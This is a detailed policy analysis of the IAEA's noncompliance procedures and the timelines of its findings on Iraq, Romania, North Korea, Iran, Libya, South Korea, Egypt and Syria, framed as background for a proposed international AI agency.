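# How long the IAEA took to find Iran and Syria in noncompliance, and what the delays mean for an international AI agency

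## How the IAEA decides that a state has broken its safeguards agreement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957, that promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for military purposes. It does most of this checking because of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons and requires the others each to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under that agreement, the state must declare its nuclear material and facilities and let the agency verify the declaration. If the state breaks the agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can formally find it in noncompliance and report it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

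The procedure has been slow. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, almost two years after the agency's staff reported the breaches, and Syria in June 2011, nearly four years after Israel bombed the reactor Syria had hidden. People who want an international agency for advanced AI often take the IAEA as their model, so it matters what caused the delays and how much of them the written rules can explain.

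The IAEA's professional staff, called the secretariat, carries out inspections and analyzes the findings. It works under a Director General, whom the Board appoints for four years with the approval of the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all member states. The Board has 35 members. Under the IAEA's Statute, the treaty that founded the agency, the outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects another 22 by region. Each governor represents a government. A finding of noncompliance is therefore a vote by governments, and the accused state may hold a seat on the Board.

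Safeguards agreements under the NPT follow a model, known as INFCIRC/153, that the Board approved in April 1971. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls these agreements "comprehensive" because they cover the nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities, not only in particular plants.

### Article XII.C, step by step

The Statute lays out the route from a breach to the Security Council in one paragraph, Article XII.C:

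1. The inspectors determine whether the state is complying, and report any noncompliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board.
3. The Board calls upon the state "to remedy forthwith" any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred".
4. The Board reports the noncompliance to all IAEA members, to the Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
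5. If the state fails to take full corrective action "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. The agency may also suspend the state's membership rights.

Each step up to the fourth is worded as an obligation, using the verb "shall". For that reason the arms control scholar Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, described the process as automatic in theory (Findlay 2016, *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*). But the process requires one judgment, the Board's finding of noncompliance, which appears in a subordinate clause of the third step with no standard of proof or procedure for reaching it.

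The rules are thin partly because the drafters expected the agency to spend most of its time on nuclear projects that it would itself supply, according to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015). They wrote Article XII.C for those projects, which is why it uses the term "recipient State" and why its penalties consist largely of withdrawing assistance. Member states later came to read it as applying to every safeguards agreement.

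The first two steps also no longer work as written. Inspectors now report to a Deputy Director General who heads the safeguards department, where teams of analysts weigh inspection results alongside satellite images, open sources and intelligence from other governments. The department usually raises a problem with the state before telling the Director General. The Director General may then summon the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital before formally reporting to the Board. According to Findlay, the reasons for this discretion are that the breach may turn out to be inadvertent, the secretariat may be mistaken, and a quiet correction is easier on both sides.

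The word "thereupon" sets no deadline until someone in Vienna decides that the inspectors' findings amount to a noncompliance report. That decision can be close. In the North Korean case, the gap between the nuclear material the state had declared and what inspectors first found was 60 grams. The secretariat's threshold for a "discrepancy" was 100 grams, and the safeguards staff debated at length before they told the Director General. According to Findlay, the IAEA's legal office concluded during the Iran case that the Director General could decide whether and when to report noncompliance to the Board, and whether to use the word at all.

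A second route to the Security Council is Article III.B.4 of the Statute, which obliges the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, even without a finding of noncompliance. Findlay suggests that the Board could use this article when suspicion is strong but proof is missing. The Board has tended to combine it with Article XII.C. Its 2005 resolution on Iran found noncompliance under Article XII.C and separately found that Iran's concealment had raised questions for the Security Council.

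### What paragraphs 18 and 19 add

The model agreement deals with breaches in two paragraphs and never uses the word "noncompliance". Paragraph 18 lets the Board call on a state to take an action without delay, even while a legal dispute is pending, if the Board decides, based on a report from the Director General, that the action is "essential and urgent" for verification.

The Board makes a finding under paragraph 19, which applies when the Board examines what the Director General has reported and concludes that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Board "may" then make the reports described in Article XII.C. Before doing so, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards already applied have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity to furnish the Board with any necessary reassurance".

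Specialists disagree about the word "may". Findlay reads the two paragraphs as a retreat from the Statute's automatic sequence that leaves the Board free to decide what counts as noncompliance and whether to report it to the Security Council. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, disagrees. Relying on a review of the negotiations that American participants compiled in 1984, he says the negotiators knew that the agency would hardly ever be able to prove diversion, and wrote "may" so that the Board could act on sufficient suspicion. He argues that once the Board has made a finding, the Statute's "shall" still requires it to report.

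Carlson's argument about the threshold is stronger. It is easier for the agency to show that it cannot rule out diversion than to prove that diversion occurred, and requiring only the former puts much of the burden on the state. On the duty to report, the Board's conduct fits Findlay's description more closely. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. After a second finding, in June 2025, it waited until September 2026 to report. Neither delay contradicts Carlson's reading, however, because Article XII.C sets no deadline for the report.

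The "every reasonable opportunity" clause is similarly open-ended. Carlson notes that the negotiators saw it as protecting the state from a hasty judgment, but also as giving the Board a further ground for acting if the state wastes its opportunities. Nobody has set how many opportunities are reasonable. In November 2022 the Board resolved that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, using the same phrase as paragraph 18. The Board did not find Iran in noncompliance until June 2025. *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (Murphy 2025) reported that the resolution cited failures going back to 2019.

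The negotiators of the model safeguards agreement did close off one possible source of delay. A state can take most disputes over its agreement to an arbitral tribunal, but it cannot use arbitration to stall a Board finding under paragraph 19, because the model agreement exempts those findings.

### No deadline and no definition

Neither the IAEA's Statute nor its model safeguards agreement sets a deadline for the secretariat to finish investigating a possible breach or for the Board to vote on the result. They describe the timing only in terms such as "thereupon", "forthwith", "without delay" and "reasonable". Both set specific time limits for other matters. The Statute requires the Board to designate its members at least sixty days before the General Conference and requires ninety days' notice of a proposed amendment, and the model agreement gives each party thirty days to name an arbitrator.

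There is also no settled definition of noncompliance for the Board to apply. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, which has no legal force, defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Alvira (2026) notes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that neither the Board nor the General Conference has tried to agree on anything more exact. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the safeguards department, wrote that it was "hard to believe" that the meaning was still in dispute more than 35 years after the model agreement (Goldschmidt, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*).

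The Board does not find a state in noncompliance for every serious breach. In the cases of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, both states had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board treated the breaches as serious but did not find either state in noncompliance. Carlson defends this distinction. He argues that noncompliance means a *material* breach, one that undermines the purpose of the agreement. Failures caused by poor training or a weak national regulator need not count if the state corrects them. A hidden enrichment plant would almost always count, and so would a refusal to cooperate that prevents the agency from doing its work, even without evidence of diversion. He proposes judging the evidence on the balance of probabilities, which he describes as the usual standard in international fact-finding.

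Carlson wants the IAEA and its members to write down a common understanding of noncompliance. Findlay doubts that this would help, because the hard cases are ambiguous and any definition would lead to disputes over how to interpret it in those cases. He may well be right about the hard cases, but the lack of a definition also lets a government that would rather wait present its reluctance as legal doubt.

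### Meetings and votes

Waiting for the Board's next regular meeting should add at most a little more than three months, the length of the winter gap. According to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page, the Board generally meets five times a year: in March, in June, twice in September (before and after the General Conference) and in November.

The Board does not have to wait even that long. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require it to be able to "function continuously". The chair, the Director General or any single Board member can have a meeting called, normally on 72 hours' notice, which the chair can waive in exceptional circumstances. The Director General must also alert the Board "as a matter of urgency" to any fact that may require it to intervene. Special sessions are sometimes called for routine business, such as the budget session that the IAEA's *Board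 to Meet on Budget* (2009) announced for that August. The Board used a special session in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council.

The IAEA's 35-nation Board can find a state in noncompliance by a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count as votes. Article VI.E of the Statute reserves two-thirds majorities for the budget and for any other questions that the Board chooses to add. The rules of procedure list these additions, which include appointing the Director General and changing the rules themselves, but not noncompliance. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrongly puts the requirement at two-thirds of the Board.

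The counts from three votes, as Murphy, FDD and Crail, in *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*, reported them, can be set against both versions of the rule:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | For, as share of all 35 members | For, as share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, finding and report to the Security Council, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 49% | 74% |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 54% | 86% |
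| Iran, report to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 66% | 88% |

All three resolutions, including the one FDD was writing about, passed with fewer than 24 votes, which is what two-thirds of the 35 governors would require. The vote counts alone don't rule out a requirement of two-thirds of votes cast, but the text of the Statute does, together with Crail's report that the Syria resolution needed a simple majority. With 23 governors voting for or against the Syria resolution, 12 votes in favor would have been enough.

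The Board seldom works that close to the legal minimum. Its members prefer to decide by consensus, which diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna", and they vote only once consensus has clearly failed. Findlay gives several reasons for holding back: the evidence is rarely overwhelming, some governors want to give the state a chance to return to compliance, and many would rather keep a case in Vienna than send it to the Security Council, where any of five states can veto action. Sponsors of a proposal also have reason to be sure of their support before a vote, because the Board cannot reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree.

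### Special inspections and early notice of new facilities

The secretariat's access to undeclared sites also affects how soon it can establish a breach, because routine inspections take place at sites the state has declared. An additional protocol, a separate agreement that a state may decline to sign, gives inspectors wider access. For states without one, paragraph 73 of the model agreement lets the agency request a special inspection when the state's information, including its explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job.

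The Director General decides whether a special inspection is necessary, and the agency and the state must then consult at once. The Board's approval may also be necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). If the state refuses, the Board can declare access essential and urgent under paragraph 18 and, if that fails, go on to paragraph 19, so a refusal can bring a finding closer. Crail reported that by the time of the Syria vote in 2011 the IAEA had used its special inspection power only twice, in Romania in 1992, at the government's own request, and in North Korea in 1993, where the government refused and an international crisis followed.

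The other provision, Code 3.1, sets when a state must tell the IAEA about a new facility. It is part of the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed rules that accompany each safeguards agreement. The original version required design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, so a state could lawfully spend years building a reactor and tell the IAEA only half a year before fuelling it. The modified version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build or authorises construction. A state that keeps a new facility secret is therefore in breach from the start, while there is still time to respond.

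Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003 and announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The Congressional Research Service points out that the safeguards agreement doesn't allow a state to make such a change unilaterally. In 2009, the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's failure to supply design information was "inconsistent with" its obligations, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that this in itself amounted to noncompliance. Later that year, Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that it had been building without notifying the IAEA. The Board adopted the adviser's milder phrase, "inconsistent with", and made no finding of noncompliance.

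## How long each finding took

The figures usually given for the two best-known delays, almost two years for Iran and nearly four for Syria, do not measure the same thing. The count for Iran starts with a report by the IAEA's own staff, and the count for Syria starts with an Israeli air strike. More than seven months passed after the strike before any government gave the agency evidence about the target. To compare the cases, it helps to split each one into five intervals:

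- *Information time* runs from the start of the breach until the agency learns of it.
- *Investigation time* runs from the agency's first information to the secretariat report that states the breach.
- *Decision time* runs from that report to the Board's finding of noncompliance.
- *Transmission time* runs from the finding to the Board's report to the Security Council.
- *Response time* runs from the report to the Council until the Council adopts a legally binding measure. For North Korea it came to more than thirteen years.

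Information time is often the longest of the five, but it can seldom be counted in days because the start of a secret programme is rarely known. The agency learned in 1992 that Romania had separated plutonium in 1985. Egypt's undeclared work was between 15 and 40 years old when the secretariat reported it. North Korea is the exception, because its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. It could not have broken the agreement much before it submitted a false declaration on 4 May, and inspectors arrived three weeks later.

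### Iran and Syria, counted the same way

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, sent the Board a first written report on 6 June. On 10 November 2003 he reported that Iran's concealment had led to "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 24 September 2005.

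That finding came 1,137 days after the press conference, 946 days after the inspectors reached Natanz, 841 days after the first written report and 684 days after the November report. It also came only 22 days after the secretariat's latest report, of 2 September 2005. (Findlay puts the gap between the first public allegations and the finding at more than two and a half years. It was in fact more than three.)

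The Board's delay is best measured from the November 2003 report, because the Board relied on that report in its finding. The resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), finds that Iran's breaches "as detailed in" the report constitute noncompliance. The June 2003 report had already listed failures to declare material and facilities, so a critic of the Board could fairly count from then, which gives 841 days. But ElBaradei told the Board that June that verification was still "work in progress". Inspectors also kept working after November 2003, and the resolution mentions questions they had not yet settled, but the Board cited only breaches it had known about for 684 days in its finding of noncompliance.

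The Board found Syria in noncompliance on 9 June 2011, 1,372 days after the strike of 6 September 2007. The agency got its first detailed information when the United States shared its evidence in late April 2008. That was 232 days after the strike, if we use the date of ElBaradei's public statement on the matter, 25 April. The secretariat reported its conclusion 1,124 days after that statement, on 24 May 2011, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). It concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. The Board made its finding 16 days later.

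The 1,372 days counted from the strike understate the delay, because the breach began earlier. Syria should have declared the reactor before building it, and the building was already standing by September 2007. Syria's atomic energy agency had been buying barite, a mineral that can improve radiation shielding, since 2002, although the IAEA could not establish that the barite was meant for the reactor.

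The IAEA found Iran in noncompliance 1,137 days after it first received detailed information, and Syria after 1,140 days. The closeness is a coincidence, and the Iranian figure is a little too low if, as Findlay relates, Washington had briefed the secretariat before the press conference. The agency had also been receiving vaguer tips about Iran since the early 1990s. In Iran's case, the investigation took 453 days and the Board's decision took 684, whereas the decision on Syria took only 16 days. Iran's "two years" were therefore the time the Board took to decide, while almost all of Syria's "four years" went on getting information and investigating.

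The table uses the same count for every case that has led to a special report to the Board. The dates for the older cases come from Findlay's study, and "none" means the Board closed the matter without a finding.

| Case | Agency first informed | Report stating the breach | Finding | Investigation time | Decision time | Transmission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | April 1991 | 11 July 1991 | 15 or 18 July 1991 | about 3 months | 4 or 7 days | 0 days |
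| Romania | late April 1992 | 16 June 1992 (oral) | 17 June 1992 (chair's statement) | about 7 weeks | 1 day | 0 days |
| North Korea | from 25 May 1992 | 31 March 1993 | 1 April 1993 | up to 310 days | 1 day | 0 days |
| Iran | 14 August 2002 | 10 November 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 453 days | 684 days | 133 days |
| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 20 February 2004 | March 2004 | 63 days | about 3 weeks | 0 days |
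| South Korea | August 2004 | 11 November 2004 | none | about 3 months | – | – |
| Egypt | by 21 September 2004 | 14 February 2005 | none | at least 146 days | – | – |
| Syria | 25 April 2008 | 24 May 2011 | 9 June 2011 | 1,124 days | 16 days | 0 days |
| Iran, second finding | by 2019 | 31 May 2025 | 12 June 2025 | about 6 years | 12 days | 454 days |

Transmission time here ends when the Board decides to report a country. It excludes the time the letter takes to reach New York, which was another five days for North Korea. The Board has delayed that decision only for Iran, and has done so twice. The second delay ended on 9 September 2026, the date of ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

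The 12 days in the last row count only from a report that the Board itself had requested. The opening of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) records that the Board asked in November 2024 for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" by spring 2025 at the latest. Governments that wanted a finding thus had more than six months to prepare one. The finding, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), refers to "several prior reports" on the same issues and to a series of Board resolutions going back to 19 June 2020. The Board took 1,819 days if counted from the first of those resolutions.

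This is a general weakness of decision time as a measure, because it is counted from when the secretariat states a breach, and the secretariat can choose when to do that. If the Director General holds back a conclusion until enough governments are ready to vote on it, the table will count a political delay as investigation time. The 16 days for Syria and the 12 for Iran show that the Board can vote quickly once it has a firm conclusion, but politics may still have delayed the process before then.

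### Iraq, Romania, North Korea and Libya

The Board made its first finding of noncompliance against Iraq, after the Gulf War. In April 1991, the Security Council ordered the defeated Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and gave IAEA inspectors much wider powers than Iraq's safeguards agreement allowed. According to David Kay, who led some of the inspections, the report drafted after the first one would simply have said that the team had seen everything and that the Iraqis had nothing. The second inspection found extensive undeclared work, and the agency covered both inspections in one report. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, told the Board that Iraq "has not been in compliance".

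The Board made its finding at a special meeting within about a week. Findlay dates the resolution 15 July in the text and 18 July in a footnote. The vote was 31 to 1, with three abstentions, and Iraq, which held a seat on the Board, cast the only vote against. All five permanent members of the Security Council had sponsored the resolution. The Board took little risk in adopting it because the Council already had the case and had assumed Iraq's guilt before the inspectors went in. Although the Board acted quickly in 1991, the agency had failed to detect the secret weapons programme that Iraq had built up in earlier years alongside its declared nuclear programme. Iraq's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972.

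In late April 1992, Romania's new government asked for a special inspection because it had found about 100 milligrams of plutonium that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had secretly separated. Inspectors confirmed this in early May. Blix reported orally to the Board on 16 June, and the next day the chair, speaking for the Board, referred to "non-compliance by the former regime" and asked Blix to inform the Security Council "for information purposes". The Board passed no resolution and held no vote, so strictly speaking it made no formal finding. But specialists count Romania with the others because the Board used the word "non-compliance" and invoked Article XII.C. No Board member had a reason to protect the former regime, and ElBaradei later wrote that the new government wanted to discredit it further.

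North Korea was the first case to follow roughly the route laid down in the Statute, and it involved neither a confession nor a military defeat. The IAEA analysed the plutonium that North Korea had declared and found that it did not match the country's account of when it had been produced. Months of talks, further inspections and disputes over access followed. Blix first asked to "visit" two suspected waste sites, avoiding the term "special inspection". He then formally requested a special inspection, which North Korea refused. In late February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite images of the site in a closed session, the first time the Board had seen a member state's intelligence. The Board called on North Korea to grant access, still without using the word "noncompliance". On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix reported noncompliance on 31 March,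 and the Board made its finding the next day by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions.

The table lists one day of decision time for North Korea, but the Board had already dealt with the substance in February. Counting from then would also be reasonable and would give a little over a month. Either way, less than a year passed between North Korea's first declaration and the finding. The breach was also unusually easy to test, because the agency had a written declaration, physical samples that contradicted it, and a refusal to let inspectors settle the matter.

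Libya is the most useful comparison with Iran. On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its weapons programmes, which had included more than a decade of secret work on uranium enrichment. British and American specialists had been visiting Libyan sites without telling the IAEA. ElBaradei met a Libyan delegation the day after the announcement, briefed the Board on 22 December and flew to Libya before the end of the year. He reported on 20 February 2004 that Libya "was in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. The Board found Libya in noncompliance in March, commended it for its cooperation and had the case reported to the Security Council for information only.

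Three months before his report on Libya, ElBaradei had used almost the same words about Iran. Neither report used the word "noncompliance". The Board nevertheless found Libya in noncompliance within about three weeks, while its resolution on Iran at the same March session made no finding. The Director General, the legal standard and the wording were the same, so the secretariat's choice of the word "breach" cannot by itself explain the delay on Iran. The consequences of a finding differed. Libya was already handing over its equipment and wanted an assurance that nobody would use the report to the Security Council to justify force. Governments were also thinking of Iran. According to Findlay, they hoped that treating Libya gently would encourage other states to cooperate.

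Goldschmidt (2018), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, would make this practice a rule. He proposes that the Board report every noncompliant state to the Security Council within a short time. The report would be purely for information if the state is cooperating, and for action if it is hiding things. He also counts Iran's delay differently, as "three crucial years", from the November 2003 report to the Council's first binding resolution in December 2006. That is a fair measure of the delay's consequences, but it is less useful for finding out who caused the delay, since it adds the Council's time to the Board's.

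### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that some of its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. The inspections that followed revealed undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s, an experiment in plutonium separation in the early 1980s and a test of another enrichment method between 1979 and 1981. The government said it had not known about or authorised the experiments. In his report of 11 November, ElBaradei called the failures to declare them "a matter of serious concern". On 26 November the Board's chair summed up the discussion in similar words, adding that the quantities had "not been significant" and that there was no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board adopted no resolution.

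The agency's own staff noticed the problem in Egypt when they found scientific publications describing materials and activities that Egypt had not declared. Inspectors visited the research centre at Inshas in October 2004, and on 14 February 2005 ElBaradei reported "repeated failures" to declare nuclear material and facilities. The Board again endorsed the report without a resolution. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, blamed the failures on neglect. He wrote that Egypt had tried to delay the first inspection because it was embarrassed by the state of the site and wanted to clean it.

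The South Korean and Egyptian cases moved about as fast as Libya's but ended without a finding of noncompliance, so a short delay doesn't prove that the Board is enforcing the rules strictly. Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, thought South Korea was clearly in noncompliance. He pointed out that it had refused requests to visit its laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003, and had declined in 1999 to acknowledge the plutonium experiments. In his view, the Board set "an unfortunate precedent", partly for political reasons, and then followed it in Egypt's case.

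The comparison with Romania supports him. Romania's breach involved about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and Blix told the Board in 1992 that small quantities did not excuse a state from observing its agreement scrupulously. In 2004 the Board treated small quantities as a reason for leniency toward South Korea. Either position is defensible, and Carlson's test of a material breach supports the second, but the Board did not announce a new standard between the two cases. What had changed was that a finding of noncompliance had greater consequences by 2004. The United States was pressing for a finding against Iran in order to send the case to the Security Council, and South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against being put in the same class as Iran and North Korea.

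### What the quick cases have in common

Confession is the most obvious possible explanation for the differences. It shortens the investigation because the agency can check a state's account instead of piecing one together while the state resists. Among the states that confessed, Romania took about seven weeks, Libya 63 days and South Korea about three months, compared with 453 days for Iran and 1,124 for Syria. Iraq's defeat had a similar effect because the inspectors arrived with the Security Council's authority. But confession does not reliably produce a finding, as South Korea's case shows, and the Board reached one on North Korea fairly quickly without a confession.

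The speed of the Board's findings depended less on agreement among the great powers than one might expect. Agreement does fit the case of Iraq. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, told Findlay that in the first three cases the Board generally accepted that noncompliance had occurred and that the Security Council should know. But China voted against the finding on North Korea. China and Russia both voted against the finding on Syria, which came 16 days after the secretariat's conclusion. They also voted against the June 2025 finding on Iran, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. That finding took 12 days. They only abstained on the September 2005 finding on Iran, which took the longest of all to decide.

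The idea fits better if it is limited to agreement among the Western powers. The United States, Britain and France backed each of the four findings in 1991, 1993, 2011 and 2025, and Germany co-sponsored the last two. In the winter of 2003, the United States wanted a finding against Iran, but Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want one. Under the majority rule, a united Western group with some support from other regions can outvote Russia and China, but a divided one has little chance. However, this explanation rests heavily on Iran between 2003 and 2005, the only long decision time on record, so any feature peculiar to that case will look like the cause of the delay.

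The Board has become harder to unite. Votes in favour fell from 31 on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran and 17 on Syria, then rose slightly to 19 in 2025. Findlay's reasons include growing politicisation, the technical complexity of the later cases, ambiguous evidence and solidarity among accused states. But decisions did not take longer as support fell, and the two narrowest votes followed two of the shorter waits.

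Nine episodes in eight countries are too few to settle such questions, and the episodes were not independent of each other. Governments chose the terms for Libya with Iran in mind, South Korea campaigned against a comparison with Iran, and the Board treated Egypt much as it had just treated South Korea. The possible causes are also hard to separate, because the states that confessed were the ones nobody wanted to punish, while those that resisted had supporters on the Board.

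The table also has a selection problem, because it includes only breaches that the agency discovered and could not settle quietly. It omits breaches that nobody has found, for which the information time is still increasing. In its first 34 years the secretariat brought the Board only one specific verification problem, over reactors in India and Pakistan in 1981, and it did not describe that as a breach. Iraq ran part of its secret programme during those years.

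Under the same rules, the Board took one day to make a finding of noncompliance against North Korea and 684 days to make one against Iran. The rules set no deadline, which allowed the Board to wait over Iran, but the lack of a deadline cannot explain why it waited in that case and not in the others.

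## Syria, 2007 to 2011: why the secretariat took so long to reach a conclusion

Almost all of the delay over Syria came before the secretariat gave its conclusion in May 2011. For the first seven and a half months after the Israeli strike, governments that had evidence withheld it from the agency. Syria then blocked the inspectors, and the secretariat spent nearly three years asking Syria to cooperate before it was willing to reach a conclusion without that cooperation.

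### Intelligence that came too late to use

Israeli jets destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. It stood near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others call al-Kibar. Syrian crews soon began clearing the ruin. According to the IAEA's May 2011 report, they removed a significant part of the equipment, covered sections of the building while they worked, and demolished and buried the rest, all within seven weeks.

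The United States first briefed the agency in April 2008, almost six months after Syria had levelled the site. A briefing straight after the strike might not have changed much, because Syria was hurrying to remove the evidence and was unlikely to let inspectors watch. The lack of a briefing before the strike probably mattered more. While the building stood, a request to visit would have forced Syria either to let inspectors see the reactor or to refuse them access to a building visible on satellite images. But the request would also have warned Syria that its reactor had been found, which a government planning an air strike would want to avoid. In its 2011 report the IAEA expressed regret that it had not received the information in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

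Israel did not help much afterwards either. When inspectors found uranium particles at the site, Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles. Israel could have helped settle the question by describing its munitions, but the IAEA noted in 2011 that Israel had provided no additional information. The Israeli government did not publicly admit to the strike until 2018.

### One visit, then refusals

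ElBaradei told the Board about the allegations on 2 June 2008, and Syria let inspectors visit the site later that month. They did not get back before the Board made its finding. Syrian officials told the inspectors that the building had been for missiles and could not have been a reactor, because the area lacked reliable electricity and enough treated water, and the country had too few specialists.

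The inspectors' samples contained particles of graphite, stainless steel and natural uranium. "Natural" means unenriched, but the uranium particles were man-made, produced by chemical processing. The agency then asked repeatedly for the construction documents, for an explanation of the site's pumps and of certain purchases, and for access to the places where Syria had taken the debris and the salvaged equipment. It also asked to visit three other locations that, according to information it had received, belonged to the same project.

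Syria refused, arguing that all of these sites were military and non-nuclear, so its safeguards agreement did not oblige it to provide more. The secretariat replied that such agreements contain no exception for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect Syrian secrets. Syria's legal argument was weak, because it would let a state exempt even a bomb factory by calling it military, but Syria still kept the inspectors out. According to *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (Schulte 2010), ElBaradei reported in August 2009 that Syria's lack of cooperation had "severely impeded" the investigation. Gregory Schulte had been the American ambassador to the IAEA until June 2009.

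Syria was more forthcoming about a small research reactor near Damascus, where inspectors had found undeclared uranium particles in 2008. Syria's first explanations did not match the samples. In November 2009 it admitted that its scientists had prepared tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it, and in April 2011 it let inspectors visit the plant in Homs that had supplied the raw material. The agency then accepted the explanation. Resolving a question about this small amount of material had taken almost three years, and Syria's defenders on the Board could now cite at least some cooperation.

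The Board shares responsibility for the delay. The released text of its June 2011 resolution lists ten earlier reports on Syria by the Director General but no earlier Board decision on the country. In 2010, American diplomats in Vienna thought a Board resolution pressing Syria to cooperate was "probably long overdue", according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 10UNVIEVIENNA59*. The Board didn't have to wait until the secretariat was sure about the reactor, because paragraph 19 of the model agreement let it act if the agency couldn't rule out diversion. It had good grounds to do so from August 2009. The 16 days it took to vote in 2011 therefore understate how long it took to act.

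### The dispute over a special inspection

The Director General could have requested a special inspection, which would have made the agency's demand for access legally binding. Neither ElBaradei nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, did so.

Outside experts called for a special inspection early. In February 2009, Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt argued in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* that the Board should find Syria in noncompliance if it refused one. In January 2010, Schulte urged Amano to request a special inspection and the Board to back him, if necessary by reporting Syria to the Security Council. By August, the new American ambassador, Glyn Davies, was telling the press that it had been "years since the IAEA had its one crack at this". Albright and Brannan cited his remark in *If Not Now, When?* to support the same demand.

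Olli Heinonen's criticism carries particular weight because he led the investigation, as head of the safeguards department, until August 2010. That November, he wrote in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (Heinonen 2010) that the agency's reluctance was putting its authority and credibility in question. After the Board's finding, he told Crail that a special inspection "would have been a logical step" and that the case would have been clearer if the secretariat had used all its powers. Bruno Pellaud, who held the same post in the 1990s, thought that if Syria had refused a special inspection, the report to the Security Council would have had "much more substance".

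The Director General also had reasons not to request a special inspection. Syria would almost certainly have refused, and the only earlier refusal, by North Korea, had led to an international crisis. A refusal would also have called for a response from the Board, which the Director General could not count on. Even in June 2011, after the secretariat had reached its conclusion, only 17 of the 35 governors voted to find Syria in noncompliance. If the Board had failed to back a special inspection, the next state to face one would have had less reason to comply. Syria had also already buried the reactor, so inspectors could have expected to learn less at Dair Alzour than at the three related locations, and Syria had had time to clean those as well.

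I think the critics still have the better argument on the narrow question of delay, because either an inspection or Syria's refusal to allow one would have been useful to the agency.

In North Korea's case, a finding followed the refused request within about two months. The secretariat could have made the same request of Syria in August 2009, 21 months before it reported its conclusion. If Syria had refused, that would have been a breach on the open record, which the Board could have judged without inferring anything from satellite images. But a refusal might also have split the Board, so nobody can say how many of those months the request would have saved.

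### How the secretariat reached "very likely"

The United States alleged that the building had held a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor built with North Korean help. In a reactor of this type, graphite slows the neutrons enough for unenriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction, and gas carries off the heat. Such a reactor is a practical way for a country that cannot enrich uranium to make plutonium. North Korea has one at Yongbyon that produces 25 megawatts of heat.

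The secretariat used commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 to compare the Syrian building with the one at Yongbyon, and found that their dimensions were similar once it allowed for the large part of the Syrian building that lay underground. A photograph from one government supported the allegation that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape. Two governments supplied images, taken shortly after the strike, that showed the interior had a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The agency obtained its own radar image of the ruin and found that it matched these images, within the limits of its resolution.

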